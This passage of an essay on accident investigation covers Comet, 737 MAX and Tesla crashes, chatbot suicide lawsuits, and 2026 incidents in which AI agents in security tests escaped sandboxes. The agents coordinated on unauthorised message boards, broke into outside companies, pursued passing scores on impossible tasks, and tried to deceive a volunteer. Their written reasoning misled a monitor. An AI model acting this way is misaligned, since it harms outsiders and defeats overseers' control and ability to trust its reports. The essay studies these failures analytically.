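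Other cases have ended without a verdict. In September 2026 Tesla settled, on confidential terms, a claim over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver. The judge had earlier called the name "Autopilot" misleading, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解* (2026). A settlement compensates the family but produces no public finding on whether the design contributed to the crash.

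### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which he had started using for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 26 August 2025. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him to rely on it, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him harmful information. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations.

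On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a statement, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly suggests a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal thoughts, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

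In November 2025, OpenAI filed its answer to the lawsuit, denying that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that any harm had resulted at least partly from Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Its terms of use required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and prohibited anyone from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had been at risk for years before he used it.

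In August OpenAI said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which amounts to a design fault because it could affect anybody who talked to the model for long enough. Its November defence instead emphasised what one user had done. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since safeguards can weaken in long conversations without having done so in this user's, and a user can break the rules either way.

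The defence is strongest on causation. Suicide usually has several causes, and a court cannot test what would have happened without the chatbot. If Raine had been at risk for years, his parents have to show that ChatGPT made a difference. The 100 referrals also help OpenAI's case, because they are some evidence that the safeguards often worked.

OpenAI's defence is weaker on foreseeability. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It published the estimate six months after Raine's death, but a company with so many users could hardly have been surprised that some of them were suicidal or under 18. OpenAI used its terms of use to tell such people what they were not allowed to do, much as Tesla used its manual to tell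 drivers where not to use Autosteer.

The parents also allege that ChatGPT itself suggested how Raine could word requests so that it would answer them. If a court accepts this, it would be hard to hold the user solely responsible for getting round the safeguards.

### Why long conversations are a design problem

A chatbot bases each reply on its training and the conversation so far. In a short conversation, a worrying message stands out and resembles the examples developers use to train and test safe replies. After hundreds of messages, the model is also responding to an established tone and its own earlier answers. Developers have fewer examples of long conversations because they take far more work to write and assess.

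Length would matter even if the safeguards did not weaken. Suppose the chance of a harmful answer to each sensitive message is p, and that each answer is independent of the others. Over n such messages:

chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance of a dangerous answer to any one message, is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one such answer is about 10 per cent after 10 messages and 63 per cent after 100. A chatbot that directs someone to help almost every time is therefore still likely to give that person a dangerous answer over 100 messages. If p also rises as the conversation continues, as OpenAI's August statement implies, the risk grows faster. A test of single questions would produce a 99 per cent success rate and miss most of this risk.

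It also means that the risk is highest for the people who use the chatbot most. Someone who is isolated and distressed is more likely to talk to it for hours, and also has the greatest need for it to work. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its newer models stayed over 95 per cent reliable in difficult long conversations, and it had introduced parental controls the month before. These changes reduce the risk without requiring a distressed person to follow the rules.

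### Other users and other courts

In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned the suicides of people aged 17 to 48, and three concerned users who said that ChatGPT had caused or worsened delusions and other psychological harm. The users were unconnected, and several of the complaints describe very long conversations.

These are allegations, and the same lawyers prepared all seven cases, so some of the similarity may come from how they chose and described them. OpenAI's August statement is better evidence that the failure recurs, because the company had reason not to admit it and could see far more conversations than any family's lawyer.

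The most important early ruling came in a case against another company, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued it after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. Conway was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution.

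This let Garcia argue about the app's design as well as the messages it had sent her son. The judge did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused his death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided those questions either.

### How a real error can leave the design in doubt

A rough way to separate the user's part from the maker's is to multiply three things:

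expected harm = number of uses × chance of an error per use × chance that the error causes harm

Suppose people make 10 million trips with a driver-assistance system. On 1 trip in 1,000, the driver stops watching for a dangerously long time, and 1 in 1,000 of those lapses ends in a crash. There will be about 10 crashes. An investigator who examines any of them will correctly find that the driver was not watching. If better monitoring halved the number of lapses, there would be about 5 crashes, but an investigator could not learn this from the evidence of a single crash.

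The same calculation limits what a company can prove by pointing to millions of uses without harm. In this example, 99.9999 per cent of trips end safely even under the worse design. That figure helps in judging whether the product is worth having, but it is little help in judging whether a cheap change would have saved half the victims. A jury can also find both the driver and the maker at fault, as the Miami jury did, because a driver's careless lapse can still be one the company could have predicted.

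Sometimes the comparison supports the company. In March 2026 NHTSA rejected a petition to recall 2.26 million Teslas over claims of unintended acceleration. CNA reported that the agency linked the concerns to drivers pressing the wrong pedal and found no evidence of a defect. Drivers of every make occasionally press the wrong pedal, so repeated incidents among unrelated Tesla owners were not enough to show that Tesla's design was to blame.

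## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026, and the explanation of misconfigured tests

Between January and July 2026, AI models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into the computer systems of outside organisations during security tests. No customer was using the models, so the developers could not blame misuse. In most cases, the developers said that somebody had left a test connected to the internet by mistake. This explains each incident by its circumstances, as the Calcutta finding explained the Comet crash by the storm.

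Developers run these tests before releasing a model to learn how much it could help a criminal. The model works as an agent, taking many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the testers describe a fictional company and tell the agent to break into its computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. They usually switch off the filters that block cyberattacks in the released product, because they would hide what the model can do. The main protection left is the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent away from real systems.

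### What the developers disclosed

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got out of a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

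A version called Opus 4.7 got into one company's database in four separate runs. Another, Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems and then gained access to a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

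Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the access was on because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security-testing company that ran the test environment. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and alignment means the model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic conceded that Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognising that a system was real, and that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal.

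Meta reported an incident on 5 August. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service, much as other companies' models had. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had also changed the other company's internal systems. According to EDRM (2026), OpenAI had reported its own incident in an Irregular test on 4 August.

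Google's case came out last, although it was older than most. On 18 September the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during an Irregular test in May. Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president for security, said the model had believed the three websites were within the scope of the test, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. Google argued that Gemini had not acted against its training because it had stopped itself each time. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported that the company also saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, thought the details pointed to human error.

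Google's claim about its safety checks is hard to assess. Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July, about two months after the test. If that was how Google found out, its own checks had missed three break-ins.

### How much the cases had in common

If aircraft from four manufacturers crash at the same airport, investigators should look at the airport before they suspect that all four designs share a fault. Irregular made roughly this argument in August. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* said that the later disclosures all concerned the issue Anthropic had first reported and were "not materially separate incidents". Irregular had invented a company name that turned out to match a real internet domain, and had left internet access on.

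This greatly weakens the case for counting Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI's Irregular test as four independent failures. But the match is less complete than Irregular suggested. Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic had reported a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents. A coincidence of names also explains why Opus 4.7 attacked one particular company, but not why Mythos 5 published malicious software that anyone could download.

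Irregular also thought the episode revealed nothing notable about any one model, because most leading models could easily have broken into the real target. That is a fair point about skill, but if several developers' models attack a real company when they get the chance, this is some evidence of a tendency they share.

Better evidence has to come from tests that Irregular did not run. The Decoder reported that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The public knows most about the Hugging Face intrusion and a set of runs by the British government.

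### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI ran this test itself, using 898 security tasks. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they got past both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

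OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, attributed the incident to more than the test set-up. The company wrote that its models had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and that it had failed to apply the safeguards it uses in its products. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* summarised this as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

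Investigators can read the reasoning these models write out before they act. METR found that some agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. Others stayed out, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". The agents were in much the same environment, so the environment cannot fully explain why some joined and others did not.

The test still made the behaviour more likely. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and METR reports that some tasks were impossible by mistake. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a previously solved one. Agents that could not finish a task honestly rarely gave up, and they looked for other ways to get a passing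 score.

OpenAI traced part of this persistence to training. One training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible rewarded attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems, and these attempts became more common. If that is right, every copy of the model had this tendency before the test began, which would make the tendency a design fault. But the fault may belong more to one model than to the whole industry. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's other model in the attack, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity.

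The explanation that training caused the behaviour depends on OpenAI's own analysis. METR sent three investigators for a total of six days, and OpenAI decided which dates they could examine and could redact their report. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, too many to read in the time, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable. Their terms excluded training, safeguards and OpenAI's planned repairs. METR's findings are therefore much stronger evidence of what the agents did in July than of what caused the behaviour.

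OpenAI had also missed a chance to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy agent activity brought down a shared internal service. OpenAI's security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The staff leading that work did not know how much the agents had been communicating. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face. The repair was sensible, but it closed only some of the routes the agents had used and did not change their behaviour.

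### AISI's 122 runs with internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access during a security exercise so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report*, which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August, covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

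| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The value of these runs is easier to see if the risk of an intrusion is split in two:

chance of an intrusion = chance of internet access × chance that the agent misuses it

AISI gave the agents access in every run, so access cannot explain why they attacked outsiders in 10 runs and not in the other 112, or why one model was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. After an accident, investigators start from a run in which an agent both had access and attacked outsiders, and they may stop at the access because it is an obvious mistake.

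AISI ran the exercise to compare two versions of it, not to look for this behaviour. In some runs it had worded the task wrongly, which led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution. This mistake was only part of the cause, because some agents went outside the task even with correct instructions. AISI also had not told the agents to keep away from outsiders.

The runs were not independent either. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left online. So 21 per cent is an unreliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave. The zero for the other five models is not very reassuring, because if each of their 44 runs had carried a 6 per cent chance of an unsanctioned action, there would still have been about a 1 in 15 chance of seeing none.

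The runs also cannot show how often a released product would do this, because AISI had switched off the safeguards. In a similar test, OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software. A model's tendency to do this may therefore rarely affect customers, as long as the safeguards work.

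The difference in rates between tests also supports the developers who blamed the test environments. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in about 1 run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 1 in 12. Mythos 5 was tested in both, so the model alone cannot explain the nearly 2,000-fold difference. The length and difficulty of the task, and what the testers told the agent, must matter a great deal.

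### Anthropic's second explanation

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew part of its July explanation. Its first search had missed some records, including those of a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious. The company still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

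But Anthropic now also faulted the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. In July, Anthropic had argued that Claude attacked real targets because Claude believed they were simulated. It now wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had said.

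Anthropic gathered new evidence by restarting Mythos 5 at chosen points in the original run and editing what it could see. If a false belief had caused the attack, clearer signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. Those signs made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic also showed individual results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without what had come before. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the results had contained enough information for the model to work out where it was.

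AI developers can come close to rerunning an incident with one condition changed, so they can separate the effects of the test environment from those of the agent's design much better than the Indian court could. The court could not fly the Calcutta Comet through the same storm again with a weaker gust.

In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from its newest model breaking off the attack by itself. But when Anthropic restarted that model from the same point, the model stopped in only about 5.5 per cent of attempts, so the original stop may have been luck.

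This matters for Google, which likewise pointed out that Gemini had stopped. Gemini stopped three times, which is better evidence than one stop. If it had a 5.5 per cent chance of stopping each time, and the three cases were independent, it would stop in all three only about once in 6,000 tries. But Gemini had already got into each system before it stopped, and the press reports of Google's explanation do not mention any re-runs.

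Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents and tested eight of its models in them. The table shows the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action in a capture-the-flag exercise, or tried to escape a sandbox during ordinary programming work.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
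| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Every model did something severely harmful in some runs, but the rate varied about sevenfold between models in the same exercise. This suggests that the tendency is widespread but stronger in some models than in others. How the models rank also depends on the test. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most likely to try to leave the sandbox, although its own chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

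The percentages probably overstate the danger, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The exercises were also simulations, so a model that treated them as simulations was right. Anthropic could not tell how far the results would apply to real systems.

In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face test, none of these eight models attacked the simulated platform. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked it in 38 per cent of runs. Since only the model differed, this is good evidence that training can produce the behaviour. The result does not show that training produced the behaviour in Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not find a definite root cause for that model's biased reasoning.

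The model's account of its situation could also mislead people and other systems. Anthropic tested a monitoring program on the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, the figure rose to about 50 per cent. Some of the press also kept to the first explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said that the environment had "lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it", although the assessment it was reporting on had just cast doubt on that belief.

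### Repairing the tests and changing the models

The misconfiguration does explain how Claude, Gemini and Muse Spark reached real companies, and it was the right thing to fix first. A properly closed sandbox protects outsiders from any model that cannot break out of it, including one with undiscovered faults, and developers can close it long before they understand biased reasoning. Anthropic also reasonably argued that ordinary use is different, because customers do not normally instruct Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

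A letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal standards for testing and containment. Such standards would make an agent less likely to gain internet access, but would do much less to prevent it from misusing that access. Misuse is still a risk whenever someone gives an agent internet access on purpose, as AISI did. OpenAI's agents also showed that a sandbox can fail even when nobody has left it open.

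OpenAI now requires that the written reasoning of its more capable models be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. Anthropic has added an impossible, misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests. AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default, and its staff must justify each exception.

The AI organisations also stopped work much sooner than the aircraft makers and airlines had. Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also records a temporary halt in training. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alarm. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for its latest models intended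 for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. BOAC kept its Comets flying after the Rome, Karachi and Calcutta accidents, and most 737 MAX airliners flew until the second crash.

Stopping an internal test is easier than grounding an airliner with passengers booked on it, although OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research. OpenAI paused testing and training but kept its products available to customers. It responded quickly only after the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its agents were getting out of their test environments.

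Anthropic has since given METR broader access than OpenAI did. The agreement between Anthropic and METR runs for an initial eight weeks and covers all four incidents. METR can see records from outside the dates of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

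## How a local explanation delays the search for a common cause

Good evidence supported the first explanation of each main failure, and most of the explanations were true but incomplete. The table shows what each one left out and how soon a similar failure followed.

| Case | First explanation | Evidence for it | What it left out | Next similar failure | What changed minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
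| Comet, Rome, October 1952 | The captain raised the nose too high | Tail marks on the runway, engines at full power | How easily other pilots might do the same, and how little margin the wing gave them | 128 days | A second accident like it |
| Comet, Karachi, March 1953 | An inexperienced pilot raised the nose too high | Witnesses, tail marks | The same mistake by another captain at Rome | None before the 1954 grounding | Comparison with Rome |
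| Comet, Calcutta, May 1953 | A storm, through gusts or the pilot's handling | A violent squall, wreckage spread over a wide area | Which part broke first, and under what load | 253 days to the next break-up, probably from a different cause | Nothing: the finding stands |
| 737 MAX, Lion Air, October 2018 | A faulty sensor, the airline's safety measures and the crew's response | A sensor had failed, and the previous crew had reported problems | How many ordinary crews would fail to stop MCAS | 132 days | The matching flight path of the second crash |
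| Tesla, Williston, May 2016 | The driver was not watching the road | The truck was visible for at least seven seconds | The car let him stop watching for minutes at a time | Almost three years to a nearly identical crash | A review of 956 crashes |
| ChatGPT, Raine, April 2025 | The user broke the terms of use | More than 100 suggestions that he seek help | Safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Unknown, but seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025 | Still disputed |
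| AI agents, January to July 2026 | Somebody left a test connected to the internet | The connection was there | Why the agents attacked outsiders once connected | Repeated incidents before developers searched their records | Re-runs with altered evidence, and tests with deliberate internet access |

The intervals are only a rough guide to the delay, because accidents recur sooner in a large fleet and Boeing was already changing MCAS when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. But in both the Rome and MAX cases, people changed their minds only after a second accident, although important evidence was available after the first. The report on Rome contained the angle at which the Comet's wing partly stalled, and the FAA had forecast about 15 more MAX crashes if Boeing never corrected the software.

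Investigators may stop searching once they find pilot error or bad weather, but the two findings affect the case for a design fault differently. A bad design can cause a pilot's error, so proof of the error leaves the design as suspect as before. A storm occurs regardless of the design and can break a sound aircraft, so finding one is a reason to suspect the design less, though seldom a reason to stop suspecting it.

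### Errors caused by the cockpit

During the Second World War, an unusual number of American B-17 bombers crashed on landing, although the aircraft worked as designed and the crews were well trained. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022) describes how Alphonse Chapanis, a military psychologist, found the reason. The levers for the flaps and the undercarriage were side by side and almost identical, so pilots under stress pulled up the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps. Pilots of the C-47 transport, whose controls were further apart and worked differently, did not make this mistake. Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to the undercarriage lever and a wedge to the flap lever, and the confusion almost disappeared.

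Anyone investigating one of these crashes would have correctly found that the pilot had pulled the wrong lever. The comparison with the C-47 pointed to the cockpit, because it is hard to see why careless pilots would all have been flying the same types of aircraft.

In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists at the same Air Force laboratory, used interviews and written reports to study 460 errors pilots had made with aircraft controls. Pilots had used the wrong control, adjusted one badly, forgotten one, or been unable to reach one in time. Walsh reports that Fitts and Jones found that practically all pilots sometimes made such errors, "regardless of experience or skill". They concluded that designers could prevent many of the errors, and the accidents that followed, by shaping and placing controls to suit their users.

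They also noticed that engineers dealt with equipment failures, while the people in charge of selection, training and operations dealt with pilot error. An accident filed under pilot error therefore went to a department that could change the pilots but not the cockpit. BOAC followed this pattern after the Rome accident when it moved Foote to freighters and changed the take-off technique.

Fitts and Jones also collected reports of 270 errors in reading instruments for *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). Pilots reported anonymously, and the researchers accepted only detailed accounts from the person who had made the error or an eyewitness. The most common single mistake was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, at 13 per cent of the total. Another 17 per cent were reversals, in which the pilot read an instrument the wrong way round and then made the problem worse. Again,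 the errors were not confined to any group of pilots or level of experience. Fitts and Jones thought better instruments could eliminate most of them, but only after much more research.

Fitts and Jones's report came out five years before the Rome accident, and the idea had already reached British officials. The report's distribution list includes two copies for the Royal Air Force delegation in Washington. Sir Vernon Brown's office may not have read them, but Peter Duffey remembered that the Comet's artificial horizon had no pitch markings, which is the kind of instrument problem Fitts and Jones were collecting.

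Fitts and Jones's method could not measure how often design caused accidents. Pilots chose which errors to describe, and may have preferred the ones they could blame on the cockpit. Nobody counted the flights on which the same controls caused no trouble. Chapanis had better evidence that design was the cause, because the error nearly stopped when he changed the levers. Fitts and Jones's classification has held up fairly well outside aviation, at least for controls. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied it to people driving cars and using computers, and found that their control errors were very similar to pilots'. The categories for reading instruments fit less well.

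### What two accidents show that one does not

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an accident like Rome should count against the design. Suppose that before any accident there is a 10 per cent chance that the Comet has a fault that leads to nose-high take-off accidents. If it has the fault, its first year of service should produce one such accident on average. If it does not, the average is 0.05, because pilots occasionally raise the nose too far in any aircraft. When accidents happen independently at a steady average rate m, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly n of them:

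chance of n accidents = e⁻ᵐ × mⁿ / n!

Dividing the chance with the fault by the chance without it gives the likelihood ratio, a measure of how strongly the evidence favours the fault. Bayes' theorem then updates the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A 10 per cent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9, so the results are as follows.

| Nose-high accidents | Chance if the design is at fault | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a design fault |
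|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.048 | 7.7 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.0012 | 155 | 95% |

One nose-high accident makes a design fault a serious possibility, and two make it very likely. Finding that the pilot raised the nose too high does not make the fault less likely, because this is true of every nose-high accident, whether or not the design encouraged the pilot to do it. The finding identifies which accidents to count. An investigator who also counts it as evidence against a design fault is treating an effect of the suspected fault as an alternative explanation.

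The calculation also shows the effect of treating the first accident as closed. An investigator at Karachi who left out the Rome accident would again count one accident and get a probability of 46 per cent. If every later accident were also considered alone, the probability would stay at 46 per cent, and a regulator that acted only above 50 per cent would never act, however many aircraft crashed. When the Australian Department of Civil Aviation considered the two Comet accidents together in October 1953, it accepted both findings of pilot error but still found reason to question the aircraft.

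These results depend heavily on how common the mistake is in a sound aircraft. If the average without a fault were 0.5 accidents instead of 0.05, one accident would raise the probability of a design fault only from 10 to 12 per cent, and two would raise it to 21 per cent. Investigators therefore need figures from other aircraft types, which they cannot get by examining one wreck.

Some facts about a pilot can explain an accident without a design fault. A drunk or untrained pilot might crash any aircraft, so his accident is weaker evidence of a fault in the one he was flying. Pentland's inexperience was partly a cause of this kind at Karachi, but inexperience could not explain the accident at Rome, where BOAC had put Foote in command of a scheduled passenger flight.

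### What a storm changes

Suppose a sound aircraft has 2 chances in 10,000 of breaking up when it flies through a violent storm, and an aircraft with a structural fault has 10 in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is then 5. If the probability of a fault is again 10 per cent beforehand, a break-up in such a storm raises it to 36 per cent.

A sound aircraft almost never breaks up in clear air. If the chance is 1 in 10 million for a sound aircraft and 1 in 10,000 for a faulty one, the faulty aircraft is 1,000 times as likely to break up, and the probability of a fault rises to 99 per cent. A faulty aircraft is more likely to break up in the storm than in clear air, but a breakup in the storm is weaker evidence of a fault because sound aircraft break up there too.

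So the Indian court was right to take the storm into account. On these numbers, the storm lowers the probability of a fault from 99 per cent to 36 per cent, still more than three times the probability before the accident. Treating the case as closed would mean acting as if the probability were close to zero. The court avoided this mistake by asking for more work on the wreckage and the controls.

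The ratio also depends on the severity of the storm. A gust strong enough to break any aircraft would make a break-up equally likely with or without a fault. The ratio would then be 1, and the probability would stay at 10 per cent. The Air Safety Board reasoned this way about Calcutta, although nobody had measured the gust.

Multiplying the ratios for Calcutta and Elba, which would give 5,000 and a probability of 99.8 per cent, is valid only if the same fault could have caused both accidents. The way the Calcutta aircraft broke up does not fit cabin fatigue, so as evidence for that fault its break-up probably has a ratio below 1. Combining accidents helps only when they share relevant features, such as the nose-high take-offs at Rome and Karachi.

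### Judging the past after the crash

People settle on an explanation early partly because of how they judge a decision once they know how it turned out. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the best-known experiments on this in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* in 2003.

Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short description of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some students estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without knowing what had happened. Others read the same passage with one of these outcomes added at the end and presented as true, though for most of them it was false. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average. Those who were told the British had won gave it 57 per cent.

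Naming an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they could not fully do so.

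An investigator who knows that a Comet failed to climb is in the same position as the students who knew the result. Knowing the outcome makes the high nose look important, and it seems that the captain should have noticed it. But Foote could see no horizon, was correcting a swing, and had only seconds to work out why the aircraft was not gaining speed. As his mistake comes to look more avoidable, there seems to be less reason to ask whether the aircraft contributed to it.

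Hindsight also probably makes Brown's failure to act on the 9-degree figure in his investigation report look worse than it should. The figure looks like an obvious warning to anyone who knows about the Karachi accident and the new leading edge, but in January 1953 it was one figure among many.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failures. The successful study, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a moderate effect in a version of the second experiment. One of the failed studies, from 2025, concluded that the original experiment was hard to replicate. The effect is therefore probably real, but it may not be strong enough to explain an official finding on its own.

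### Liability and the moral crumple zone

Makers also have a strong financial reason to prefer operator error as the explanation, even when they honestly believe the operator was at fault. A finding that a pilot or driver caused an accident usually affects one claim, but a design fault affects every copy of the product, and a court decision about it can help everyone the product harmed.

Legal rules can make even a small share of blame worth a lot of money. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who loses $100,000 and is 1 per cent at fault. Under comparative negligence, the American rule that reduces compensation in proportion to fault, that person can recover $99,000. Under contributory negligence, which bars anyone who was even partly to blame, the same person gets nothing. A company facing a claim under contributory negligence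 can therefore defeat it by persuading the jury that the victim made some mistake, without showing that its product was sound.

The American car industry took a similar view of crashes for decades. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the campaigner Ralph Nader attacked the idea that each crash was an isolated event caused by a reckless driver. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use his argument in *Unsafe at any AUC* to accuse AI developers of passing responsibility for safety on to front-line engineers and users. They also cite the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that injured and killed patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators repeatedly discounted reports of trouble because they had too much confidence in the machine's design.

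Liability can also help uncover a fault. A victim's lawyer has a strong incentive to look for evidence against a rich manufacturer, and the Miami jury that put a third of the blame on Tesla had heard such evidence.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave a name to the tendency to blame the nearest person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can likewise absorb the blame, protecting the technology's reputation. She applies the term to cases where the operator had only limited control over what happened, and she does not assume that anyone shifted the blame deliberately.

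One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline. An Associated Press report two months later also led with the operators, and mentioned only at the end that the control room made it hard to tell what was going on.

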